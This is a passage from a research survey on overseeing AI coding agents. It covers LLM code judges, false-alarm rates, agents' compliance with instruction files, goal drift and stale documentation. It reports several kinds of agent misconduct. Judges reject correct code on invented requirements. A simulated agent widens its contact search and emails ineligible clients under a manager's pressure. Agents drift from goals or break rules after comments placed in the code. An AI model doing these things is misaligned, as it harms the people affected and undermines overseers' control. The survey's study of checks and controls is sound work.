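A model judge can reject correct code or accept faulty code, and a study that reports only one of these errors can make a bad judge look good. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both. They took more than 700 small programming tasks, paired each description with a correct and a faulty program, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run anything. On HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks, the results were as follows:

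| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix |
| :---- | ----: | ----: | ----: | ----: |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 2.4% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 6.7% | 48.8% | 4.9% |
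| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 17.1% | 84.1% | 6.1% |

Asking a model to explain its verdict and repair the code made it more likely to reject both correct and incorrect code. On another set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5 percent of correct programs even when asked only for a verdict.

Nearly half of the 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an input that would show it. Another 14 percent relied on a requirement the model had made up. For example, a model might fail Toolshed's session limit because the site doesn't warn members before it signs them out, though no line of the statement requires a warning. Jin and Chen propose treating the model's repair as evidence by running the original and repaired programs on the same tests. If the original already passes, the complaint was probably unfounded.

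*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier study by Jin and Chen (2025), tested gentler prompts. When GPT-4o described the requirement, then the code's behaviour, and only then compared the two, it recognised 85.4 percent of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4 percent. But the experiment included no faulty code. A judge that approved every program would have scored 100 percent, so part of the improvement could be leniency.

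Newer models do better on narrower questions. *CheckerBench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with the majority answer of human reviewers on 600 yes-or-no questions about programs that search code for security flaws. The model said yes in 23 of the 268 cases where the majority said no (8.6 percent), and no in 21 of the 332 cases where the majority said yes (6.3 percent). In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which scores software designs against one written criterion at a time, a model agreed with a human reviewer 89.9 percent of the time, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6 percent).

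These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Jin and Chen, who knew which programs were faulty and did not depend on anyone's opinion. The models and the questions have also both changed, so it is hard to say which accounts for the improvement. Subjective criteria remain difficult. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that current models mostly fall short of a matched human baseline when they judge qualities of code such as conciseness. It is better to ask a model whether a page displays another member's phone number than whether the page respects privacy.

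### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to Toolshed and 50 break a rule. Suppose also that a checker catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other changes.

| | Changes | Flagged | Not flagged |
| :---- | ----: | ----: | ----: |
| Break the rule | 50 | 45 | 5 |
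| Follow the rule | 950 | 95 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |

Of the 140 flags, 45 (32 percent) are real. A developer who investigates them will find nothing wrong two times out of three and may soon stop investigating. The checker is still useful, because the developer can find nine-tenths of the violations by looking at only 140 changes, and only 5 of the 860 unflagged changes are violations.

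The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how common violations are. If 43 percent of the changes broke the rule, about the rate in SWE-CC, the same checker would raise 444 flags, and 387 of them (87 percent) would be real. The share depends just as much on the false-alarm rate. With 50 violations, a checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates on HumanEval would raise about 298 flags, of which only 49 would be real. A checker that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of compliant changes would raise about 55 flags, of which 45 would be real.

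False alarms also add up across a document. If ten rules apply to a change and each checker independently has a 10 percent chance of flagging it wrongly, a change that follows all ten still has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one flag. This is another reason to use exact programs wherever a rule allows it and model judges only for the statements that need them.

A second checker with the same accuracy could review the 140 flagged changes. If its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 real violations and 9 or 10 of the 95 false alarms, so roughly 81 percent of the remaining flags would be real. If both checkers misread the rule in the same way, the second would confirm all 95 false alarms.

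### When one agent writes everything

The same dependence can hide faults. Suppose one agent writes Toolshed's spec, code and tests, and takes "the same tool" in the third line to mean the same kind of tool. The spec then allows only one drill reservation a day, the code rejects a second member's reservation, and the test confirms the rejection. Every check passes, even though the library has two drills and one goes unused every Saturday.

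Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had agents draft their specs, and nearly all relied mainly on tests written by agents. Most users of the tools read the specs only in part or asked other agents to review them. In the public repositories, bots wrote 68.5 percent of the line-by-line comments on specs.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has already written the wrong code. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, then asked for tests both in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and in a new one containing only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests from the same conversation detected about 14 percent of the faults, and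 tests from the description alone detected 25 percent.

The weaker tests ran more than 95 percent of the code's lines on average, so measuring how much code they ran would not have exposed the problem. Many tests reached the faulty behaviour but expected the wrong result. Prompting the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't raise detection to the level reached with the description alone. In a related comparison, showing a model the description together with the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone.

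Both percentages are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect and because the models were small or fairly old. But other experiments have also found low detection rates. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) finds that generated tests catch at most about 30 percent of faults, even when the model receives the written specification and inputs that trigger the fault.

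The problem also persists with formal methods. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote mathematical specifications for incorrect programs, and a verifier checked the programs against them. When an incorrect program passed, the specification had more often copied the program's mistake than been too weak to rule it out. When it copied the mistake, the verifier produced a valid proof that the program did the wrong thing. With GPT-5.5, copied mistakes explained 82 percent of these passes.

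### Separate reviewers and human-written criteria

The easiest remedy is to have tests written in a new conversation, from the document and without the code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the same model did considerably better this way, so a team doesn't need a second vendor to benefit. It does need a good document, because tests written from a spec won't catch a misreading already in it. A test writer that sees only "one drill reservation a day" will test for that. It should therefore start from the line the volunteers approved, not from the agent's expansion of it.

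A different model may bring different assumptions, but not reliably. Ullrich and colleagues warn that reviewing agents may share assumptions with the agents that wrote the code. They also describe a project that is moving more than a million lines of old COBOL code to Java, where the team has a more independent check because it can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. Most new features have no old program to compare against, but a team can often use something else that the agent didn't produce, such as past bookings or a paper form.

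Acceptance criteria written by people can also catch the misreading before it spreads. If a volunteer writes "On Saturday, Ana and Ben can each reserve one of our two drills", the agent's code fails this example at once, even if the volunteer doesn't know that the word "tool" is ambiguous. The practitioners mentioned earlier favour this habit, but no controlled experiment has tested it.

People will also forget cases and sometimes write the wrong thing. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), which studies tests based on specifications, concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human. For each important line, someone who knows what the members want could write one or two examples with the expected result before the agent starts, and forbid the agent to change them. A separate agent can then add dozens of variations that would be tedious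 to write by hand. If one of its tests contradicts an example, the volunteers should decide which is right, since they know how many drills they want to lend.

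## How closely agents follow the document

A team that has a set of checks can count how often agents pass them. Researchers have done this with commits from public projects, with benchmark tasks and in simulations. The better agents follow 60 to 70 percent of individual instructions, but they seldom follow all the instructions that apply to a task. They may also stop following an instruction partway through a long task, or when somebody presses them for a result that the document rules out.

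### Instruction files in real projects

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 public repositories, and 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while those versions were in force, so they could judge each commit against the instructions that applied at the time.

An AI model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and classed 6,552 of them as explicit, concrete and checkable from the finished files. This excluded "Run the linter", for example, because running a linter (a program that looks for style errors) leaves no trace in a commit. A second model wrote ten candidate checkers and ten test cases for each remaining instruction. The researchers kept a checker if it passed at least two of the cases and its results largely matched those of another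 candidate. This left 4,123 checkers, but only 2,053 had a commit to check that touched the right type of file. The results therefore cover about 14 percent of the candidate instructions.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 percent of the commits to which it applied, close to the 57 percent in SWE-CC. However, very few instructions were anywhere near the average:

| Agents followed the instruction in | Instructions | Share |
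| :---- | ----: | ----: |
| Every applicable commit | 1,116 | 54.4% |
| Some applicable commits | 171 | 8.3% |
| No applicable commit | 766 | 37.3% |

Part of this split comes from small samples. Half the instructions had three applicable commits or fewer, and 540 had only one, so their compliance rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2 percent were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had a 60 percent chance of following any instruction on each commit, only about 9 percent of instructions (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) would be at an extreme after five commits, so compliance seems to depend much more on the instruction than on chance.

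Agents will probably miss an instruction again if they have already missed it several times, and a team can look for such instructions in its own history. This pattern also makes spot checks misleading, because a reviewer who happens to pick three instructions that agents always follow learns almost nothing about the others.

Faulty checkers would produce the same split. The researchers reviewed 94 of the accepted checkers and found that 67 (71.3 percent) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file asks for test files named after the module, "such as `test_login.py`", such a checker might require `test_login.py` in every commit and fail nearly all of them. Many other checkers pass a commit when they find nothing relevant in it. The researchers filtered out commits without the right type of file, but some irrelevant ones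 will have remained. A checker that makes the same mistake every time pushes the result for its instruction towards "always" or "never". Nobody has measured how many of the 766 instructions in the last row are there for this reason.

The checkers also read whole files, not just the changed lines, so they could count someone else's earlier violation against an agent. Compliance may also overstate the file's effect, because an agent might have worked the same way without the instruction. Voria and colleagues had no comparison group without the file.

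Compliance varied by type of instruction:

| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
| :---- | ----: | ----: |
| Building and running | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Only the difference between implementation details and testing remained significant when the researchers required more commits per instruction. The low figure for development process may well be real, but just seven of its 50 instructions had five or more applicable commits. Security had only 18 instructions, too few to say much about the limits teams probably care about most.

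Copilot's commits complied at an average rate of 66.0 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for Claude Code and 51.2 percent for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained under the stricter requirement. It doesn't show that Copilot follows instructions more closely, though, because the three agents worked in different projects, whose files contained different instructions.

### Meeting every statement at once

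Agents that satisfy 60 or 70 percent of constraints on average may still produce few changes that satisfy all of them. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) built 358 tasks from real GitHub issues in 23 repositories and attached constraints to each, such as editing only one folder, reproducing a bug before fixing it and adding a test for it. Fixed programs and a model judge then checked the code and the agent's sequence of actions. They tested 19 combinations of ten models and two agent programs, OpenCode and Cline.

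The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1 percent of the individual constraints but satisfied the whole checklist in only 19.0 percent of tasks. The other 18 combinations satisfied it in 1.0 to 12.3 percent of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a working fix in 43.6 percent of tasks, so at least 56 percent of its working fixes (24.6 of 43.6 percentage points) failed some item on the checklist.

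Small failure rates compound when an agent must meet every statement in a document. If an agent meets each statement with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it meets all *n* statements with probability *pⁿ*. *ANCHOR* has 2,836 single constraints and 600 items about how they relate, such as whether the agent did one thing before another, for an average of 9.6 items per task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69.0 percent of all items. If its failures were independent, it would pass all the items in a task of average length with probability 0.69^9.6, or 2.8 percent.

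The measured figure is nearly seven times higher, so independence is a poor assumption here. An agent that doesn't reproduce a bug also fails the item about doing so first, so one mistake can count as two failures. Leaving out the 600 relation items raises the prediction to about 6 percent (0.701 to the power of 7.9), still well below the measured 19 percent. Checklists also vary in length and tasks vary in difficulty, so failures are concentrated in some tasks while others have none. If all checklists were the same length and failures were concentrated in as few tasks as possible, about 69 percent of tasks would have no failures. *StateGate* (2026) derives an exponential fall in compliance as constraints accumulate, but it explicitly assumes independence, and the *ANCHOR* figures are a good reason not to use its formula as a forecast.

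The table below shows how demanding full compliance is. It gives the chance that an agent meets every statement if failures are independent. If failures tend to occur together, the real chance is higher.

| Chance of meeting one statement | All 6 (Toolshed's document) | All 9.6 (an *ANCHOR* task) | All 24 (an average instruction file) |
| ----: | ----: | ----: | ----: |
| 69% | 11% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
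| 90% | 53% | 36% | 8% |
| 95% | 74% | 61% | 29% |
| 99% | 94% | 91% | 79% |

The 24 is the average number of candidate instructions per file in the study by Voria and colleagues. Few tasks involve every instruction in a file, so the column for 24 is the worst case.

A second benchmark, *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It gave 11 models 100 projects to build over an average of seven rounds, with about 13 constraints per round. The best model, GLM-5.2, missed about 20 percent of the constraints. Most models met every constraint in fewer than 10 percent of rounds, and almost never did in the later rounds. Compliance declined less over time for constraints in the project's policy file than for those in the user's messages, which supports writing lasting limits into a file. The models also had more trouble when the user changed an existing constraint than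 when the user added one.

The 19.0 percent in *ANCHOR* should be read with care because the scoring treats a missing line in the final report and a broken public interface as equally bad. When a task ranks two constraints and the agent correctly gives up the lower one, the task still counts as a failure. Some constraints, which were written by a model, may also have been impossible to meet. Five engineers audited 50 tasks and judged 94 percent of the constraints feasible. If the other 6 percent were scattered independently, with about eight constraints per task, nearly four tasks in ten would contain an infeasible one, and even a perfect agent could not come close to 100 percent.

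Agents complied least often with constraints on reporting what they had done (41.0 percent), followed by those on workflow (50.1), tool use (55.7) and testing (56.6). They complied more often with limits on what they could modify (66.6). When one step had to come before another, they complied 46.7 percent of the time. Both *ANCHOR* and the study of real commits found weaker compliance on testing than on the code itself. As in SWE-CC, many of the failures are visible only in the trajectory. The judge is also least reliable when checking the order of steps, and sometimes accepts the right steps in the wrong order.

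The agent program can affect compliance as much as the model does. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5 percent of all items when run in OpenCode and 30.8 percent in Cline. A team that changes either one should measure compliance again.

### A manager who wants a bigger number

Unlike these benchmarks, *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a workplace where somebody argues against the constraints. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Of 415 invented contact records, 14 met all three conditions. Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. In the most forceful message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day", but none of the messages gave permission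 to contact anyone else.

One version of the agent's prompt stated the task and the three conditions. The other described the job only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting.

| Purpose in the prompt | Messages from the manager | Runs that widened the search | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
| :---- | ----: | ----: | ----: |
| Stated | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Stated | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
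| Stated | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Not stated | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

(The last column leaves out emails that went wrong because two records for the same person contradicted each other.)

The abstract compares 2 of 15 with 13 of 15 and describes six requests, but the full results show that the 2 comes from the runs with three messages. The fair comparison, with six messages on both sides, is 4 of 15 against 13 of 15. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.003), whereas the difference between 2 and 4 easily could.

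Nobody had told the agent about the conditions, so the 13 should not be read as disobedience. They show what can happen when a firm's compliance officer knows its limits but nobody has written them down. In the worst run the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible, 131 had given no demonstrable consent and 75 were ineligible for other reasons.

The search column may matter more to anyone designing a check. In all 45 runs under repeated pressure, the agent left out one of the conditions in at least one search of the contacts. When the prompt stated the purpose, such searches returned as many as 213 ineligible people, but the agent usually looked at the list and decided not to write to them. A checker that read only the sent emails would have found nothing wrong in 11 of the 15 runs with six messages, although in each of those 11 only the agent's decision not to write to ineligible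 people prevented a violation.

The wider search may not itself be a violation, because the stated purpose limits who gets an email but doesn't expressly limit whom the agent can look up. Toolshed's fourth line has a similar gap. An agent could print every member's phone number in its log while repairing the profile page, and the finished page would still hide the numbers. If the volunteers object to that, they need a line about what agents may read and a checker that looks at the trajectory.

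All the runs in the table used only deepseek-chat. In two further runs without a stated purpose, gpt-4o also widened its search, and in one it emailed 28 ineligible people before it ran out of steps. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The paper fairly describes itself as an existence proof. It shows that this failure can happen and that stating the purpose made it much rarer in one invented firm, but it doesn't show how often real agents fail this way.

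### Goal drift over long tasks

The runs in which the agent knew the conditions and eventually gave way are examples of goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in agents that managed a simulated investment fund with a single goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it owned. News stories and emails then pushed the agents towards the opposite goal, profit. The drift score is the share of the available money that an agent invested in line with its goal when there was no pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

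The researchers tested four models on 20 variations of the simulation. When the prompt only stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The researchers then added a few sentences to the prompt, making the stated goal the agent's only one and telling it to ignore the other, which almost eliminated the drift.

Firm wording helped less when an agent had to change course. In a harder version, agents first pursued profit as a temporary goal and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed more often by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

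The agent's distance from the original instruction in a long context seems to explain only a small part of the drift, since most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense but kept the rest of the conversation, drift grew with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern in their own record. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

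If agents copy the pattern in a record, they might also do so when the record is another agent's. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On their own, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from it. In a longer test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned.

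Some of this drift is closer to inertia. In the test with a temporary goal, many models invested new money correctly but kept the shares their predecessor had bought. The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in a prescribed order, most models recovered fully after taking over.

Coding agents often take over work from other agents, so inherited drift could matter to a software team. Starting a new session removes the previous agent's trajectory but leaves its code in place. Menon and colleagues tested only inherited records, and it is unclear whether a codebase full of violations has the same effect.

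Text inside the code can affect how closely agents follow the document. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, put a rule in AGENTS.md and had agents carry out 12 programming requests in a row. The rule favoured one side of a conflict between efficiency and security, convenience and security, or usefulness of data and privacy. In half the experiments, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. Three models did ten runs of each experiment.

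GPT-5 mini showed the starkest drift. Its rule was to save time by relying on an earlier sign-in check instead of repeating the check before each sensitive payment operation. With comments urging more security, it went from no violations at the first request to violations in every run by the ninth. It drifted little when the rule and the comments were reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave up convenience for security under pressure, but it rarely broke a rule without that pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 instead sometimes stopped anonymising personal data after comments that the raw data was more useful, and it openly acknowledged the rule it was breaking.

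Some of these violations look like good judgement. One rule required passwords in the source code, and a developer would have good reason to refuse. Some comments were also attributed to a security reviewer or the legal department, so an agent could reasonably wonder whether the rule was still in force, but it should have asked, because anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment. If somebody left a note in Toolshed's code that sessions longer than ten minutes are unsafe, an agent might shorten the limit to ten minutes, and members would lose their half-finished reservations because of a note that the volunteers never saw. The experiment also shows why checking an agent's compliance on its first task is weak evidence that it will comply on its ninth.

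### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it is good for | What it leaves open |
| :---- | :---- | :---- |
| Mined commits | Agents' work in ordinary projects, under rules that developers chose | Whether the file caused the behaviour; conduct that leaves no trace in a commit |
| Benchmarks | Comparing agents on the same tasks, including their trajectories | Whether generated constraints resemble a team's own |
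| Simulations | Whether one change, such as stating the purpose, makes a difference | How often the situation comes up in practice |
| Incident reports | How serious failures come about | How common they are, since nobody reports a run that went well |

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) attributes 244 incidents, 44.6 percent of those it examined, to agents that failed to give an instruction enough priority. This percentage is a share of failures, so it does not measure how often agents comply.

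The studies are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting a compliance rate. They use different models, rules and checkers, and even the most recent don't cover the newest models. A team can get a better estimate by running each check on its own last 20 or 30 commits to which the check applies and reporting the result for each statement separately. Because agents in real projects tend to follow a given instruction either always or never, even a short history should reveal some of the statements they ignore, along with some faulty checkers.

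### Remedies that researchers have tested

Voroshilov also tested four controls on the agent that had not been told its purpose. The first showed the agent its authorised purpose at every turn. The second made the search tool refuse any search beyond the eligible clients. The third checked each email against the purpose before it went out, and the fourth logged the agent's scope.

| Controls | Runs that retrieved ineligible contacts | Attempts to email them | Runs that emailed them |
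| :---- | ----: | :---- | ----: |
| None | 15 of 15 | Nothing to block them | 13 of 15 |
| Check before sending, log | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 per run, all blocked | 0 of 15 |
| Repeated purpose, check before sending, log | 11 of 15 | None | 0 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 | None | 0 of 15 |

The experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that each control is sufficient by itself. No run had only the repeated purpose or only the restricted search, and the log had no effect on the outcomes. Only the check before sending clearly worked without the other active controls. Those runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 with all four controls, because the agent kept trying and being refused. In two of them, the agent sent no emails, even to the eligible clients.

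Repeating the purpose seems to have stopped the agent from trying, since the check never had to block anything in those runs. Repetition also restores a rule that the agent software has dropped while compacting a long conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that agents that had lost a rule this way took actions they had previously refused. But it is unclear how much repeating a purpose improves on stating it once. Without any controls, four of 15 runs went wrong when the prompt stated the purpose at the start, and the difference between four and none could be chance. Zero failures in 15 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18 percent. In the coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues, the rule was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, yet the comments still led GPT-5 mini to eventually break it in every run.

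Restricting tools and checking actions don't depend on the agent's judgement in this way. If the search tool can return only eligible clients, the manager's tenth message has no more effect than the first. But somebody has to express the limit in a form that a program can apply. That was easy in the simulation because eligibility depended on three fields in a database, though the duplicate records still caused mistakes.

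This approach suits Toolshed's sixth line. If the team never gives the agent the password to the live database, it doesn't have to rely on the agent to stay out, though it should also make sure that no test script contains the password. Restricting tools can't enforce the line about double reservations, because the agent has to edit the reservation code to do its job and no single command breaks the line. For that line the team still needs the test with Ana, Ben and the two drills. It should run the test after every change, since an agent that passes once may fail after a later change.

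## How documents go out of date and how to detect it

Running the test with Ana, Ben and the two drills after every change helps only as long as the volunteers still want what it tests. If they decide to keep one drill back for repairs, the document and the test are both out of date, but the test still passes. A script can detect some kinds of outdated content, but others can be found only by asking people what they want now.

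### Why documents fall behind

Documents often go out of date because the code they describe has moved. On July 14, 2026, the developers of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, moved a group of tests from `tests/ifds` to `tests/analysis/ifds` but left the old folder in the test command in their AGENTS.md. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied this line and two similar ones from other projects in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. After the code moved, people edited the three files 2, 13 and 4 times without correcting the outdated lines. In one of the projects, a second instruction file already gave the new location.

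A decision can also change. After Supabase, a database company, upgraded its dashboard to version 19 of the web library React, an instruction to skip React 19 patterns stayed in one of its agent files for another 13 days. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) includes this case and explains why such lines are easy to miss. "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command, but it may only record how the code looked when somebody wrote it. If the team later switches to a logging library, a reader can't tell from the wording whether the line was a decision or a habit.

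Urgent fixes and many small changes bypass the document. One practitioner told Agarwal and colleagues that "there is no time for spec-driven development" when a live system needs an emergency fix, and another warned that a small change might affect ten other features.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that instruction files grow through frequent, small additions. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 943 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from a collection of agents' work. These added 4,297 headings to instruction files and removed 1,099, a ratio of about four to one. The ratio suggests that people and agents rarely look through a file for lines to remove, but it doesn't prove that anyone kept text they should have deleted, because new files naturally grow.

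Often nobody is assigned to check whether a file is out of date. Averaged over four file formats, 18.8 percent of the files that Shanto and colleagues examined had a section on owners or contacts, and 26.6 percent had guidance on when to update the file. Many projects also keep a separate file for each brand of agent, and editing one doesn't update the others. Of 386 pairs of sections on the same subject, 62 (16.1 percent) gave guidance that would make agents behave differently. For example, in Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different programs for checking JavaScript formatting. Some of these differences may be intentional, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of their projects.

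### Outdated documentation before agents

Documentation for human readers has the same problem. In surveys from 2003 and 2005, more than two thirds of participants considered their system's documentation outdated. In the Open Source Survey of 2017, 93 percent of respondents had come across incomplete or outdated documentation, and 60 percent of contributors rarely or never worked on documentation.

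In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) cite these surveys and then measure the problem directly. They built DOCER, a program that extracts names of functions, settings and files from a project's README and wiki pages and looks for them in the code. If a name was in the code when somebody last edited the page but is now gone, DOCER marks the reference as outdated. They ran it on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and on more than 2,000 projects from Google.

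| | Most popular projects | Google's projects |
| :---- | ----: | ----: |
| Outdated reference at the time of the scan | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Outdated reference at some point in the project's history | 82.3% | 29.7% |
| Average time that the current outdated references had been wrong | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

In June 2018 a developer renamed a setting in glog, Google's logging library. An installation guide still used the old name when Tan and colleagues reported the error, and the maintainer then deleted the whole page.

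The average of 4.7 years overstates how long outdated references usually last, because a scan at one moment mostly catches the ones that last longest. In the popular projects, about 45 percent of the references that were eventually fixed were gone or correct again within a month, though in some of these cases somebody had only deleted code and then restored it. An outdated reference that survives its first few weeks may well stay for years.

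Maintainers did not always agree that a flagged line was wrong. Tan and colleagues reported suspected outdated documentation to 15 Google projects. Maintainers of four projects agreed, four called it a false alarm and seven had not answered. In one of the false alarms, a setting had disappeared from the code, but users with several versions of Python still needed it to install the software.

### Comparing two snapshots

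Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, tried DOCER on instruction files in June 2026, leaving its search patterns unchanged. They started from an existing collection, dropped empty files and files that only pointed to another file, and drew 356 repositories at random from the remaining 4,420. These contained 612 files. For each file, they took the following steps:

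1. Copy the repository, including its history.
2. Extract everything in the current instruction file that looks like a name from code, such as a function, a constant or a file path.
3. Search for each name in the code as it was when somebody first committed the instruction file, leaving out READMEs and other files for agents.
4. Search for the same names in today's code.
5. Compare the results. A name that was there at the start and is missing now is stale, and a name missing from both snapshots is discarded as noise.

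The search patterns produced 29,454 candidates, of which 18,048 were in the code at the start. Of these, 230 (1.3 percent) had since disappeared. They were in 82 repositories, or 23.0 percent of the sample. At least half of those repositories had one stale reference, and the worst had 20. One AGENTS.md file named a conversion script that was no longer in the project.

One of the two researchers then inspected 50 of the 230 references by hand. Only 32 were outdated. Twelve were false alarms, mostly ordinary words that had once appeared in the code, and six were unclear.

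The method's mistakes are easier to see in a small example. Suppose Toolshed's instruction file contains these four names:

| Name in the file | In the code at the start? | In the code now? | Result | Correct? |
| :---- | :---- | :---- | :---- | :---- |
| `src/bookings`, since renamed | Yes | No | Stale | Yes |
| `SESSION_LIMIT`, described as 30 minutes but now set to 60 | Yes | Yes | Valid | No, the description is wrong |
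| `src/loans`, which somebody added to the file last year and has since removed from the code | No | No | Discarded | No, the reference is outdated |
| "Inactive", an ordinary word that once appeared in the code | Yes | No | Stale | No, nothing is wrong |

Which outdated references a scan finds depends on its first snapshot. Tan and colleagues' scan of current documentation started from the last edit of each page, so it would have missed the pyflow line, because the test folder had already moved before that file's last edit. Starting from the file's first commit avoids this problem but misses references added later, like `src/loans`.

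### Why 23 percent is not a prevalence

False alarms inflate the figure of 23 percent for repositories with outdated instruction files. Suppose each flag has a 64 percent chance of being genuine, independently of the others. If each of the 82 flagged repositories had only one flag, about 52 would really have an outdated reference. If every repository with several flags had at least one genuine one, the number would be about 67. That is 15 to 19 percent of the sample, but this range is rough because the 64 percent comes from one person's judgement of 50 references.

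The omissions lower the figure, probably by more than the other mistakes raise it. The scan misses references that people added later, and it also can't detect a wrong number next to a correct name, a convention the team has dropped, or a description of the architecture that no longer fits. Nobody knows how common these are in instruction files. The margin of error that Treude and Baltes give, 18.8 to 27.2 percent, covers only the random variation from sampling repositories, not either kind of mistake. They treat their result as a sign that the method works on such files, not as a precise prevalence, which seems right.

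Most instruction files are young, and the same files may contain more outdated references in three years. Comparing their rate with the 28.9 percent for popular projects would therefore mean little, even if the two studies had used the same starting snapshot.

### Scans worth running

A team can benefit from the scan without knowing how common the problem is. The scan can run automatically with every change, and a false alarm takes perhaps a minute of a developer's time. Mehtiyev and colleagues used a more selective version to find their cases. A script checked every path in an instruction file against the repository and its history, and two agents then reviewed whether each flagged line still presented the path as current. The agents' review would probably remove many of DOCER's false alarms, since a model can distinguish a file name from an ordinary word, and a warning about a deleted folder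 from an instruction to use it.

A weekly job that runs every command in the file would catch the outdated pyflow command, which finds no tests and ends with an error. Waiting for agents to report such lines is less reliable because they usually work around them. In the 732 runs of Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, no agent corrected the file.

Treude and Baltes list older tools that could find other kinds of decay, including checkers for code comments, interface descriptions, architecture and installation instructions. They haven't yet tested these tools on files for agents. Comparing version numbers would be a good place to start, since it could have caught Supabase's reference to React 18 on the day of the upgrade. If a team keeps trace links, a link marked suspect can also prompt someone to reread the statement.

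### Files that nobody has edited

Many instruction files and specs have never changed since they were first saved, but they are not necessarily out of date. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies committed 73.8 percent of their AI configuration artifacts once and never modified them. These artifacts include rules files, tool settings and definitions of specialised agents. Xu and Wu cite the figure to support their statement that most instruction files are never brought up to date, but it doesn't show how many of the files needed updating.

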